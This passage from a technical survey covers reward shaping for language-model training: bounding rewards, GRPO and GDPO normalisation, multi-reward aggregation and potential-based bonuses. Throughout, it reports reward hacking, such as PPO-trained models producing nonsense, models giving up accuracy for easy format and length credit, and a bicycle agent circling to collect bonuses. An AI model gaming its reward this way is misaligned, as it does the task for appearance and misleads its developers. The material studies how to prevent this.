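which is the average predicted probability of beating those answers. The default is M = 10, but a single reference answer gave similar results. With no reference answer at all, the sigmoid did much worse.

The January 2026 version of the paper tests PAR on Gemma2-2B, a Google model with 2 billion parameters. Fu and colleagues first trained the model on good example answers, then trained a reward model that agreed with about 70% of held-out comparisons. They ran PPO for one pass over about 33,000 examples, with a KL penalty of β = 0.005. They then used a larger model, DeepSeek-V3, to compare the resulting model's answers with those of the pre-PPO model on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of general instructions.

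The first column of numbers gives the win rate at the end of the epoch. The second corrects that win rate for the judge's preference for long answers. The third gives the corrected win rate at the checkpoint with the highest win rate on a separate test set.

| Reward | Win rate at end | Length-controlled, at end | Length-controlled, best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score (plain PPO) | 0.4% | 0.1% | 70.5% |
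| Clipped to within one standard deviation of the running mean | 0.0% | 0.0% | 70.6% |
| Standardised by running mean and standard deviation | 0.1% | 0.0% | 69.9% |
| Centred log-sigmoid | 53.8% | 47.6% | 72.2% |
| Min-max scaling | 70.9% | 67.0% | 69.0% |
| PAR | 75.4% | 70.8% | 69.4% |

At the end of the epoch, PAR is clearly ahead of most alternatives. By then, plain PPO had collapsed into reward hacking. When asked to outline a presentation about microchips in aerospace, the PPO-trained model produced ornate nonsense. According to the paper's summary, PAR leads every competitor by at least 5 percentage points, but in the table its lead over min-max scaling is 4.4 points.

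At the best checkpoints, the advantage disappears. All the methods in the table score between 69.0% and 72.2%, with the log-sigmoid highest. PAR scores lower there than at the end of the epoch, which gives some idea of how noisy these differences are. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that PAR does not improve peak performance. It keeps performance high for longer, so the developer has more time to stop training before the model deteriorates. This matters most when nobody can measure true quality often enough to find the peak.

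### Better ordering or steadier training?

The success of min-max scaling suggests that the sigmoid's shape explains only part of the result. Min-max scaling subtracts the lowest score so far and divides by the range so far. At any one moment, this is a positive affine transformation, so it preserves the reward's preferences over gambles. Its only effect on the KL-penalised optimum is to make the penalty stronger. If the scores span 20 points, dividing by the range has the same effect as raising β from 0.005 to 0.1. Fu and colleagues also compared penalties of 0.01 and 0.1 on the raw reward and found that the stronger one reduced reward hacking. The benchmark results don't include plain PPO with a stronger penalty, so they don't show how much of PAR's lead would remain against that baseline.

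Standardising is also affine at any one moment, but it failed completely. It divides by the standard deviation, which is much smaller than the range, so the rewards stay large relative to the penalty. Clipping bounds the reward, but it failed too. Its bounds follow the running mean, so they rise with the policy's scores, and the policy can keep moving towards them. In PAR, by contrast, the reference answers come from the starting model and do not change. These explanations are inferences from the formulas, since the experiments varied several things at once, but they suggest that a bound needs to be set relative to a fixed reference.

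In the formula for the optimum, with β = 0.005, one extra point of raw score multiplies an answer's boost by e²⁰⁰, so the penalty does almost nothing to limit an overrated answer. After the sigmoid, an answer 5 points above its reference is within 0.007 of the maximum reward, so no other answer can have more than 3.8 times its boost, whatever its score.

PAR's advantage may come more from steadier training than from a better ordering of answers. Fu and colleagues found that the critic's error was smaller and steadier with PAR than with raw scores. When they used GRPO, which has no critic, they saw no reward hacking even with raw scores.

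Two further results suggest that shape also matters. When Fu and colleagues extended training to a second epoch, PAR kept its gains but min-max scaling lost them. They also tried a sigmoid three times as steep, with its centre 3 points above the reference, so that the reward was almost flat where training began. The policy trained with it learned slowly at first and later showed reward hacking.

The paper also proves that, among rewards whose average equals σ(r − r_ref), the sigmoid minimises the variance of the policy's training updates. One such reward is a coin flip that gives 1 with probability σ(r − r_ref) and 0 otherwise, and replacing it with its average removes noise. Min-max scaling and the log-sigmoid have different averages, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer the sigmoid to either of them.

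Fu and colleagues also checked whether the predicted probability of beating the reference matched DeepSeek-V3's verdicts. The two agreed fairly well up to a predicted probability of about 0.8. Beyond that, the actual win rate fell while the prediction kept rising. A probability of 0.8 corresponds to a lead of only 1.4 points, where the sigmoid still has 64% of its maximum slope. The sigmoid therefore continues to reward higher scores well after they have stopped indicating better answers. A designer could cap the reward at such a limit, but would have to measure the limit for each reward model.

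### Where to put the centre

Wang and colleagues centre the sigmoid at the 85th percentile because that worked well, and PAR sets the centre using ordinary answers from the starting model. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) instead derive a centre in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*. They treat a score r as the true measure of what the user wants and ask which reward between 0 and B leads a KL-penalised model to the highest average r.

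Raising the reward for one answer makes the trained model give that answer more often and all others less often. This increases the average of r exactly when the answer's own r is above the current average. So every answer above the average should get the maximum reward, B, and every answer below it should get 0. This threshold must equal the average r that the model reaches after training on the resulting reward. Wang, Lin and colleagues find it for each prompt by sampling answers from the starting model and solving an equation numerically.

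If the starting model's scores are spread evenly over a range, the threshold is a fraction σ(B/(2β)) of the way up that range, which is 73% for B = 2β and 88% for B = 4β. The sigmoid's centre should therefore be well above the starting model's average, and higher still when the reward is strong relative to the penalty. Wang and colleagues (2024) chose the 85th percentile by experiment, which is between these two values, although they used a different function for a different goal.

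A hard threshold gives all answers on the same side of it the same reward, and a small error in the score r can move an answer's reward from 0 to B. Wang, Lin and colleagues therefore replace it with a sigmoid, Bσ(α(r − m)), centred on the threshold m, where α sets the steepness. They tested it by steering two 8-billion-parameter models during generation, without changing their weights. In one setting, the average score was 2.95 without steering, 3.10 with the raw reward, 2.96 with a capped reward, 3.18 with a sigmoid centred on the average and 3.37 with one using the derived centre.

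Some of this gain may come from stronger optimization. In the paper's motivating example, a model gives a politically slanted answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time, and the user values them at 1 and 2. With β = 1, training on those values raises the share of neutral answers to 23%. Changing the rewards to 0 and 3 raises it to 69%, but with only two answers, keeping the original values and reducing β to one third has the same effect. In the experiments, the researchers tuned the optimization strength for the raw reward and used the same setting for the other methods, and the main results don't include KL distances. GPT-4 rated the shaped answers at least as good as the unshaped ones in about 67% of comparisons. That figure includes ties, so two equally good methods would also score above 50%.

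### Heavy-tailed errors

A bounded reward is most useful if the reward model occasionally makes enormous mistakes. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the score as the true value of an answer plus an error. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any exponential e^(−at) as t grows. They prove that if the errors are heavy-tailed, some policies earn an arbitrarily high average score with an arbitrarily small KL penalty, while the true value of their answers barely improves.

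Their proof uses a policy that behaves almost exactly like the starting model. With probability 10/t it gives an answer that scores above t, and otherwise it answers as usual. This raises the average score by about 10, whatever t is. The KL divergence depends on how rare such answers were in the starting model:

| Chance of a score above t in the starting model | KL divergence for t = 1,000 | KL divergence for t = 1,000,000 |
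|---|---|---|
| t⁻³ (heavy-tailed) | 0.15 | 0.0003 |
| e^(−t) (light-tailed) | 9.9 | 10.0 |

When errors are heavy-tailed, looking for rarer and more extreme ones achieves the same gain with almost no penalty, whereas with light-tailed errors the penalty stays at about 10. Kwa and colleagues show that relaxing the penalty makes the true value of the answers grow without limit if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value is itself unbounded and light-tailed.

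Squashing each answer's score to between 0 and 1 removes the loophole, because changing a fraction 10/t of the answers can then raise the average by at most 10/t. If the designer instead averages the raw scores and then applies the sigmoid, one extreme answer can still lift the whole average. Kwa and colleagues point out that this makes the problem worse, because once the squashed average is close to its maximum, the policy can gain only by reducing the KL penalty, which it does by returning to the starting model's behaviour on nearly every answer.

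Existing reward models don't seem to produce heavy-tailed scores. Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 random token sequences and 16,000 sequences written by a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, and most of the score distributions looked roughly normal. They also searched for text that would get an extreme score from Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model. The best result scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33. It was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would add 13 units of KL divergence and raise the average score by only about 0.02. The search covered a tiny part of all possible text, and the two reward models tested were small by current standards.

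Reward hacking happens anyway, and Kwa and colleagues suspect that this is because errors are not independent of true value. Suppose a reward model is accurate about excellent and terrible answers but erratic about mediocre ones. Even if its errors average zero at every level of quality and have light tails, the highest scores will still go mainly to mediocre answers that it overrates. Squashing the scores makes training favour these answers less strongly, but they still rank highest because the sigmoid is an increasing function.

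Bounding a reward can also introduce error. Kwa and colleagues give the example of an agent that trades shares, where a few huge gains and losses make up much of the true result. Clipping the reward removes the agent's incentive to take them into account. A reward model's score is easier to bound safely because its extreme values are usually the least reliable.

### Ranks instead of scores

Another way to bound the reward is to replace each score with its quantile, the share of the starting model's answers to the same prompt that score lower, counting ties as half. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2024) calls this the calibrated reward. Like PAR, it estimates how often an answer beats the starting model's. PAR averages predicted probabilities, whereas the quantile only counts which answer scores higher. The quantile therefore stays the same under any strictly increasing transformation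 of the score, including an arbitrary shift or change of units for each prompt.

However, the quantile ignores how large the score differences are. If ten reference answers to an easy prompt score between 1.00 and 1.09, the Bradley-Terry model gives the best only a 52% chance of beating the worst. Their quantiles still run from 0.1 to 1, so training treats what may be noise as a large difference in quality. A sigmoid centred in the middle of the group gives them all rewards between 0.49 and 0.51. Like the sigmoid, a quantile reward saturates as the policy improves. With ten reference answers, every new answer that beats all ten gets the same reward.

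Quantiles also make the KL-penalised optimum easy to calculate. In *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025) use the fact that the starting model's quantiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the normalising constant Z is β(e^(1/β) − 1) for every prompt, where β is the strength of the KL penalty. A given β therefore has the same effect for every prompt and every reward model. With β = 0.1, the best possible answer becomes 10 times as likely as before and a median answer about 15 times less likely. They calculate that if the reward were instead a normally distributed raw score, estimating Z by sampling at the same β would take about 10⁴⁰ answers.

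Knowing Z makes it possible to train the model on individual scored answers without pairing them. On a set of programming problems, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model passed 32.7% of tests after this training, compared with 20.9% before it and 30.2% after DPO, a common method that learns from pairs of answers. The two methods differ in more than the reward, so the comparison doesn't show how much the quantile itself contributes.

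### When the system will draw several answers

The best transformation also depends on how people will use the model. Using the quantile q as the reward maximises the chance that a single answer beats the starting model's, less the KL penalty. Using log q makes the model imitate best-of-n selection, because both reweight the starting model's answers by a power of q (e^(log q/β) = q^(1/β)). Balashankar and colleagues prove that for any procedure applied to the model's answers, there is a transformed reward for which ordinary KL-penalised training gives the best policy. They designed transformations for two cases: keeping the best of several answers, and resisting an attacker who tries many times and keeps the worst. Their win rates were 3–8% higher than those of other training methods under the same procedures.

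For a system that keeps the best of k answers, the right curve can bend in the opposite direction from the log-sigmoid. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (Matrenok, Menet and colleagues, 2026) shows that the curve's slope at a given score is kF^(k−1), where F is the share of the trained model's answers that score no higher. With k = 4, the slope is 0.004 at the 10th percentile, 0.5 at the median and 4 at the top. The curve barely penalizes poor answers, because the system will discard them, and mainly rewards making excellent answers more likely. The log-sigmoid would waste training effort on improving the discarded answers.

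When answers can only pass or fail, no transformation of the reward can change their order on a single prompt, but it can change which prompts training concentrates on. Matrenok, Menet and colleagues show that the reward for a pass should be k(1 − p)^(k−1), where p is the trained model's chance of passing on that prompt. With k = 4, the reward is about 2.9 when p is 10% and 0.004 when p is 90%. On mathematics and programming tasks, training on single answers with this reward matched a method that trains on groups of answers, and needed far fewer answers.

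## Training that rescales rewards within a group of answers

The best policy under a KL penalty depends on how far apart the rewards are, so squashing them changes what a model learns. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) samples several answers to the same prompt and rescales their rewards before using them. This removes much of the information about how far apart the rewards were, and can undo much of the effect of a sigmoid.

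### How GRPO works

Where PPO relies on a critic's prediction, GRPO uses the average reward of the group of answers. If the rewards in the group have mean m and standard deviation s, answer i gets the advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − m)/s.

Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and answers with negative advantages less likely, and advantages further from 0 have a stronger effect. If all the rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is 0 and the group has no effect.

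This formula cancels any positive affine transformation of the reward. If the designer replaces r with ar + b, where a is positive, GRPO removes b when it subtracts the mean and a when it divides by the standard deviation. Dividing a reward by 20 therefore no longer acts like a stronger KL penalty, as long as the penalty is a separate term in the training objective.

In a group of two answers, a strictly increasing transformation of the reward doesn't change the advantages, because the better answer always gets 1 and the worse one −1. With more answers, a curved function can change how the advantages are spaced.

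### Saturation that disappears

Suppose a reward model gives four answers scores of 6, 7, 8 and 9, and the designer applies a sigmoid because anything above 5 is good enough.

| Raw score | Advantage from raw scores | Sigmoid | Advantage from sigmoids |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | −1.34 | 0.9975 | −1.64 |
| 7 | −0.45 | 0.9991 | 0.05 |
| 8 | 0.45 | 0.9997 | 0.68 |
| 9 | 1.34 | 0.9999 | 0.91 |

The squashed rewards differ by less than 0.0024, but the advantages are as large as before. Training therefore keeps pushing the policy towards higher scores even where the designer wanted it to stop.

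Going further into saturation doesn't help. For high scores, σ(x) is close to 1 − e^(−x), so raising all four scores by 10 divides every gap between the rewards by about e¹⁰, and GRPO cancels that factor. In exact arithmetic, scores of 16 to 19 get practically the same advantages as scores of 6 to 9. GRPO does keep the relative sizes of the gaps. At high scores, the worst answer stands out and the others bunch together, so training mostly discourages the worst one. At low scores, the best answer stands out instead. With scores of −9 to −6, it gets an advantage of 1.64 and the other three get negative advantages. This may be one reason Fu and colleagues gained little from squashing when they trained with GRPO.

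Rescaling magnifies rounding errors in the same way. If the program stores the four sigmoids in bfloat16, the first becomes 255/256 and the others become 1. The advantages are then −1.73 for the first answer and 0.58 for each of the others, so training treats the answers that scored 7, 8 and 9 as equally good and strongly discourages the one that scored 6.

To avoid dividing by zero, programs usually add a small constant ε to the standard deviation. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues, 2026) uses ε = 10⁻⁴. The four sigmoids have a standard deviation of 0.00092, so this constant makes their advantages only about 10% smaller. For scores of 10 to 13, the standard deviation is 0.000017, and the advantages shrink to 14% of what they would be without the constant. The constant therefore restores saturation, but at much higher scores than the designer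 intended.

A larger ε would restore saturation sooner. With ε = 0.01, the advantages for scores of 6 to 9 fall to about 8% of their size without ε, while those for a group whose rewards have a standard deviation of 0.2 stay at 95%. Not dividing by the standard deviation also preserves saturation, but then the scale of the reward matters again.

### Adding components before normalising

With several components, GRPO usually adds them first and normalises the total. If component k has weight wₖ and standard deviation sₖ within the group, and the total has standard deviation s, the advantage is

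A = Σ (wₖsₖ/s) Aₖ,

where Aₖ is the advantage the answer would get from component k alone. Each component therefore counts in proportion to its spread within the group as well as its weight, on top of the hidden weights that a sigmoid's scale and centre create.

Take four answers with safety scores of 9, 8, 7 and 6 and helpfulness scores of −1, 0, 1 and 2. The raw scores have equal spreads and every total is 8, so all the advantages are 0. Squashing only the safety scores reduces their spread from 1.12 to 0.00092, which makes helpfulness about 1,200 times as influential as safety. Squashing both makes it about 250 times as influential. This is sensible here because all four answers are very safe, so the most helpful one should rank highest.

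So a saturated component has little effect under GRPO only when another component varies within the group. If the four answers were equally helpful, all the spread in the total reward would come from the safety scores, and safety would again produce full-sized advantages.

### GDPO normalises each component first

Adding the components before rescaling can also hide differences between answers. With equal weights, an answer that is correct but badly formatted gets the same total as one that is wrong but well formatted. Liu and colleagues proposed GDPO (group reward-decoupled normalization policy optimization) in 2026 to preserve more of these differences. GDPO calculates a separate advantage for each component within the group, adds these advantages using the designer's weights, and then rescales the sums across the batch (all the answers in one training step). The last step doesn't change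 the sign of any sum, because the advantages in each group already add up to 0.

For a saturated component, this is the same problem as with a single score. The table compares the two methods on the four safe answers after a sigmoid on both components.

| Safety score | Helpfulness score | GRPO advantage | GDPO advantage before the last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | −1 | −1.41 | −0.49 |
| 8 | 0 | −0.41 | 0.27 |
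| 7 | 1 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| 6 | 2 | 1.23 | −0.41 |

GDPO discourages the most helpful answer because its squashed safety score, 0.9975, is slightly lower than the others'. Olaleye and colleagues show that, if we treat the standard deviations sₖ as fixed, GDPO gives component k a weight of wₖ/sₖ on each prompt. A given difference in a component therefore counts more when that component varies less on the prompt, except that a component that is exactly constant drops out.

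They suspect that this wasted some of the training in their own experiments, where a small Qwen model learned to call software tools with rewards for accuracy, format and length. Among answers with some accuracy, the length reward could only lie between 0.61 and about 0.76. When all four answers in a group had some accuracy, the format reward was constant, and GDPO scaled the small differences in the length reward up to full size. Dividing each component by its spread over the whole batch avoids this if the component varies more between prompts than within a group, but it can have drawbacks. With two rewards, a version that used the batch-wide spread reached a slightly lower training reward than GDPO (0.965 against 0.986, over three runs).

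The evidence for GDPO over GRPO is mixed. Liu and colleagues reported 32.8% accuracy for GDPO on a tool-calling benchmark, compared with 30.2% for GRPO. In experiments by Olaleye and colleagues, GDPO did better on new prompts with three rewards (0.446 against 0.397), but GRPO did as well or slightly better with two and four rewards.

### When easy components crowd out a hard one

The collapse that Yuan, Fan and colleagues observed in mathematical training came from summing the reward components under GRPO. They call it aggregation-induced reward hacking because it can happen even if every component measures something useful. Every component already lay between 0 and 1, as in the translation experiment.

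Between steps 35 and 40, accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090, while format and length together rose from 1.187 to 1.883, out of a possible 2. The length component gave full credit to any answer of up to 2,800 tokens and none at 3,000, where generation stopped. A very short answer earned no more length credit than a 2,800-token answer, but it was an easy way to finish before the limit with the required tags in place. A careful attempt that reached the limit could lose credit on all three components.

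Comparing answers within a group makes recovery harder. Each group had eight answers. If every problem were equally hard, the chance that all eight are wrong would rise from 9% to 47% as accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. When all eight are wrong, accuracy doesn't vary within the group, so only format and length can influence the update.

The remedy, Adaptive Multi-Reward Projection, adjusts each component's weight during training. It multiplies three factors, one that is larger when the component lags behind the others, one when it varies a lot, and one when it has stopped improving. With average rewards of 0.2 for accuracy and 0.97 for each of the other two components, the first factor alone would give accuracy about 11 times the weight of either.

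The table shows average results on three mathematics benchmarks for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, all on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Training | Accuracy | Format | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 |
| GRPO, fixed equal weights | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 |
| GRPO, changing weights | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 |
| GDPO, fixed equal weights | 52.5 | 86.2 | 85.8 |
| GDPO, changing weights | 57.2 | 66.4 | 65.8 |
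| PPO, fixed equal weights | 54.3 | 53.5 | 55.8 |
| PPO, changing weights | 57.8 | 49.3 | 59.4 |

Most of the damage is specific to GRPO with fixed weights. GDPO probably does better because it strengthens any component with a small spread, whether that component is saturated or rarely succeeds. If one answer in eight is correct, that answer's accuracy advantage is 2.65, while a component on which half the answers succeed gives advantages of 1 and −1.

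The changing weights raise accuracy but considerably lower the scores for format and length. Under the designer's original equal weighting, the GRPO model with fixed weights still scores better, averaging 75.4 against 66.8. If the designer would consider that model a failure, equal weights did not reflect what they wanted. But fixed weights that favoured accuracy two to one over each of the others reached only 45.9%, so choosing better weights at the start was not enough here.

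These are single training runs, and the collapse didn't always happen. With a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, fixed equal weights raised accuracy from 8.5% to 15.9%, and changing weights raised it to 18.6%. Yuan, Fan and colleagues found a milder form of the problem when they rewarded answers for being correct and for citing sources. One model cited a document containing the answer, Rob Davies, but wrote a fluent description of a government department and never gave his name.

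### Priority inversion

A designer may want one component to decide which answers training encourages and another only to refine the choice. Yuan, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization*, point out that adding advantages doesn't guarantee this. If an answer's advantage is −0.5 for correctness and 1 for brevity, the sum is positive, so training encourages a wrong answer. They call this advantage priority inversion. A smaller weight on brevity makes inversion less common but can't rule it out.

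Their fix applies a squashing function to the conflict itself. If P is the advantage from the primary component, Q the one from the auxiliary component and α the auxiliary weight, the combined advantage is

P + αQ if P and Q don't have opposite signs, and P(1 − tanh(α|Q|/|P|)) if they do.

The factor after P is always positive, so the auxiliary component can shrink the primary advantage but can't reverse its sign. In the example, with α = 1, the result is −0.018 instead of 0.5. The method then subtracts the group's mean and divides by its standard deviation again. This can change the signs of the results, but any answer with a positive P still ranks above any answer with a negative P.

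Even with that guarantee, training can still encourage a wrong answer. Suppose a group contains a correct long answer, a wrong short answer and two wrong long answers. Plain GRPO, with equal weights for correctness and brevity, gives them advantages of 1, 1, −1 and −1. The new rule gives about 1.51, 0.29, −0.90 and −0.90. The correct answer now ranks first, but training still encourages the wrong short one because its advantage is positive.

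The main test used an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on mathematics, with correctness as the primary component and staying within 8,000 tokens as the auxiliary one. When the model always chose its most likely next token, average accuracy was 59.9% with the new rule, 51.0% with GRPO, 50.9% with GDPO and 53.4% before training. The new rule also had the highest share of answers within the limit, at 87.6%, compared with 81.2% for GRPO. With random sampling, the new rule still led in accuracy (60.0% against 52.5%), but GRPO kept more answers within the limit (96.9% against 89.9%). On a test of tool use, accuracy was 89.9% with the new rule and 87.7% with GRPO, with the same average number of tool calls.

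Squashed safety scores would be a poor choice for the primary component. Among the four safe answers in the earlier table, the rule gives the least helpful answer 0.08 and the most helpful one −0.60 before the final rescaling, because the most helpful answer is slightly less safe than the group's average. A pass-or-fail safety score avoids this. If all four answers pass, P is 0 for each, and helpfulness determines their order.

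Pass-or-fail scores have a different weakness. P is also 0 when every answer in a group fails, so training would then encourage the most helpful of several dangerous answers. Li and colleagues use a gate that counts the secondary component only if the primary one succeeds, which gives all of those answers the same reward. Yuan, Diao and colleagues consider this a drawback of gates because differences between failed answers can be informative. They may be right about wrong answers in mathematics, but a designer has little reason to make dangerous answers more helpful.

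### Giving saturated components less weight

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, address the problem that GDPO creates for saturated components. They keep GDPO's separate advantages but multiply each component's weight by

(1 − uₖ)^γ,

where uₖ is the component's average reward over the batch, expressed as a fraction of the way from its lowest to its highest possible value. A component close to its maximum therefore loses influence. The exponent γ sets how quickly, and γ = 0 gives ordinary GDPO. The rule needs both a lower and an upper limit for every reward, which a sigmoid supplies and a log-sigmoid doesn't.

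If the four safe answers made up the whole batch, the average squashed rewards would be 0.999 for safety and 0.595 for helpfulness. With γ = 0.75, safety would have about 1% of the weight of helpfulness, and the most helpful answer would get the highest advantage, as it does under GRPO. Its advantage would be positive for any γ above about 0.05.

GRPO already does something similar with pass-or-fail components. If each answer passes with probability p, the component's typical spread is √(p(1 − p)), which shrinks as p approaches 1. But it also shrinks as p approaches 0, so GRPO gives a component that nearly always fails as little influence as one that nearly always passes. The new rule instead keeps the weight on a component that nearly always fails.

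The most careful comparison used a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model trained to give correct, short answers. Before training, the model averaged 47.8% accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks and 2,212 tokens per answer. It averaged 42.6% and 487 tokens after training with GDPO, and 49.9% and 856 tokens with γ = 0.75. The γ = 0.75 result comes from only two training runs, which differed enough that the gain over the untrained model may be noise, though the lead over GDPO is much larger. On a separate evaluation, correctness rose from 0.448 with GDPO to 0.533 with γ = 0.75, and the length reward fell from 0.997 to 0.923. The two rewards add up to almost the same total in both cases, so the rule mainly exchanged some length reward for correctness.

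Results on other mathematics tasks were less striking. The new rule was more accurate than GDPO in 12 of 15 comparisons, but more of its answers exceeded the length limit in 10. The best γ was 0.5 in one study, while 0.75 was chosen in another. When 30% of length rewards were set to 0 to test the effect of an unreliable length reward, correctness fell by 5.9 percentage points with GDPO and by 2.1 to 2.7 points with the new rule. These results come from single runs.

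Using the batch average is risky for safety. Suppose 98% of answers are safe and score 1, and the rest score 0. With γ = 0.75, the weight on safety falls to about a twentieth of its original value, and it is equally low for the few prompts that still produce dangerous answers, which need safety training most. A designer could set a minimum weight for safety or exclude safety from the reweighting.

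### Counting correlated components twice

The number of components also affects what the reward emphasises. If two components with weights of 0.5 always rise and fall together, they act like a single component with a weight of 1. Partial overlap has a similar but smaller effect. In the tool-calling experiments by Olaleye and colleagues, secondary rewards counted only when accuracy was positive, which made all the rewards correlated. They calculate that, with normalisation across the batch, covariance between components would make up 34% of the variance of the weighted sum with two rewards and 57% with four.

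Whether this is a mistake depends on what the designer intends the weights to do. It isn't a mistake if the goal is to maximise a weighted sum of the raw rewards. But a designer who gives length a weight of 0.3 may not want length to count for more just because longer answers also tend to be more accurate.

Their method, WAS-PO, removes the overlap by whitening, a transformation that turns correlated quantities into uncorrelated ones. For two components with weights w₁ ≥ w₂ and correlation ρ, the new weights are

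(w₁ + w₂)/(2√(1 + ρ)) ± (w₁ − w₂)/(2√(1 − ρ)),

with the plus sign for the first component and the minus sign for the second. The second weight becomes negative if ρ is greater than 2w₁w₂/(w₁² + w₂²), and training then works against that component. With weights of 1 and 0.3, this happens above a correlation of 0.55. At 0.98, the new weights are 2.94 and −2.01.

This happened in an experiment on school mathematics, where the format reward counted only for correct answers. The two rewards were almost identical at first, and the model learned to give correct answers in the wrong format. The average format reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13. Accuracy still rose, but only to 0.81, while it reached 0.86 under GDPO.

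On tool calling, WAS-PO's training reward was 3.8% higher than GDPO's with three rewards and 3.9% higher with four, but 1.5% lower with two. The gains did not carry over to new prompts, where accuracy was about the same as GDPO's with three rewards and 0.03 lower with four. WAS-PO also normalises across the batch, and the experiments with three and four rewards don't separate the effect of that change from the effect of whitening.

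Olaleye and colleagues do not recommend their method for improving accuracy on new prompts. They also advise against whitening a safety reward unless its final weight cannot become negative, since training could otherwise favor answers with lower safety scores. If two components measure nearly the same thing, they suggest merging them or leaving them unwhitened. Merging lets the designer set one weight for the shared property without estimating a correlation.

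## Adding shaping bonuses without paying for the wrong behaviour

Squashing and reweighting change how much existing scores count. Reward shaping can also mean adding a reward for something the designer doesn't value in itself, such as getting closer to a goal, because the original reward comes too rarely to learn from.

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, describe the best-known failure of this kind. They trained an agent to balance a bicycle and then ride it to a goal, at first rewarding it for riding towards the goal without penalising it for riding away. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes their account that the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. It earned the bonus on the part of each circle that led towards the goal and received no penalty on the rest.

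### Bonuses that cancel

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, trace such failures to the form of the bonus and propose a safer one. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′. The potential can be any function of the state. Ng and colleagues suggest basing it on the distance to the goal or on the subgoals reached so far.

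Over an episode of T steps, the discounted bonuses add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γᵀ⁻¹[γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_{T−1})] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

Every potential between the first and the last appears twice, with opposite signs, so the total shaping bonus depends only on the first and last terms. The policy does not affect the starting state, so it cannot change the first term. If the last term is zero, shaping adds the same amount to the expected return of every policy and leaves their full ranking unchanged.

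In a task that never ends, the last term shrinks to 0 if γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022, *Calculus on MDPs*). In a task that can end, the potential must be 0 in every terminal state for the term to vanish. The same applies when the program cuts an episode off after a fixed number of steps (Müller and Kudenko, 2025, *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*).

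A small version of the bicycle task shows the difference. The agent starts at A, two steps from the goal, and can move between A and B, which is one step from the goal. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 10, and γ = 0.99. The plain bonus adds 1 for each step towards the goal and nothing for a step away. The potential Φ is minus the distance to the goal, so Φ(A) = −2, Φ(B) = −1 and Φ(goal) = 0.

| Route | Original return | Plain bonus | Total | Potential-based bonus | Total |
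|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, goal | 9.90 | 1.99 | 11.89 | 2.00 | 11.90 |
| A, B, A, B, goal | 9.70 | 2.95 | 12.65 | 2.00 | 11.70 |
| A, B, A, B, … for ever | 0 | 50.25 | 50.25 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

With the plain bonus, even one detour scores higher than the direct route, and never arriving scores highest. The potential-based bonus adds exactly 2, which is −Φ(A), to every route, so the routes keep the order of their original returns.

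Moving from A to B earns 0.99 × (−1) + 2 = 1.01, and moving back earns 0.99 × (−2) + 1 = −0.98, so each lap gains 0.03 before discounting. Discounting cancels this gain because each lap postpones the later bonuses. But the gain remains if the program computes the bonus with γ = 0.99 and then trains on undiscounted returns. A thousand laps would then earn 30, three times as much as the goal. Training for language models commonly uses γ = 1, so a designer who borrows a shaping formula from another field should check that the bonus and the returns use the same γ.

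### What happens at the end of an episode

Setting the terminal potential to 0 can produce odd-looking rewards. Suppose the potential is minus the distance to the goal in metres and the bicycle falls over 20 metres away. The fall earns 0 − (−20) = 20. An agent that stays upright collects the same 20 in smaller amounts on its way to the goal, so the bonus doesn't favour falling. If the designer gives the fallen bicycle a potential of −20 to remove this reward, the total bonus depends on where the episode ends, so the guarantee no longer holds.

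The odd reward can still mislead an agent early in training. The agent has received 20 for falling but has never reached the goal, so it may keep falling. If the designer adds 100 to the potential of every state except the terminal ones, the same fall gives a reward of −80, and the agent may become too cautious to try any ending. The best policy is the same in both cases. Müller and Kudenko warn about both effects, and consider shifted potentials less suitable for tasks with short episodes or important differences between endings.

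With γ = 0.99, lowering all non-terminal potentials by 100 adds 1 to the reward for every ordinary step and 100 to the reward for ending the episode. The extra reward for ending is 100 because that is the discounted value of an extra 1 per step forever. The correction for the loitering robot was a special case of this, since it rewarded the robot for the steps it would have taken after finishing.

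The guarantee covers which policy is best, but not how quickly training finds it. Müller and Kudenko cite a result that, for a fixed potential Φ, shaping has the same effect as adding Φ to the agent's initial value estimates and training on the original reward. The potential is therefore an initial guess that training can correct, and its effect depends on the agent's other initial estimates. Müller and Kudenko tested this in a 25-by-25 grid, using the true optimal values as the potential, which should be the best guidance available. The agent learned quickly when its other estimates started at 0, but when they started at 1 or −1, it had not converged after 100,000 training steps.

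Positive potentials can also penalise small improvements. With γ = 0.99, an agent in a state with a potential of 50 must increase its potential by about 0.5 to receive a positive bonus, because discounting takes 1% off the new potential. Each smaller gain produces a negative signal, although the ranking of policies remains correct.

### Is a potential the only safe bonus?

Ng and colleagues also prove that, without further assumptions about the environment, no other kind of added bonus is guaranteed to leave the optimal policies unchanged.

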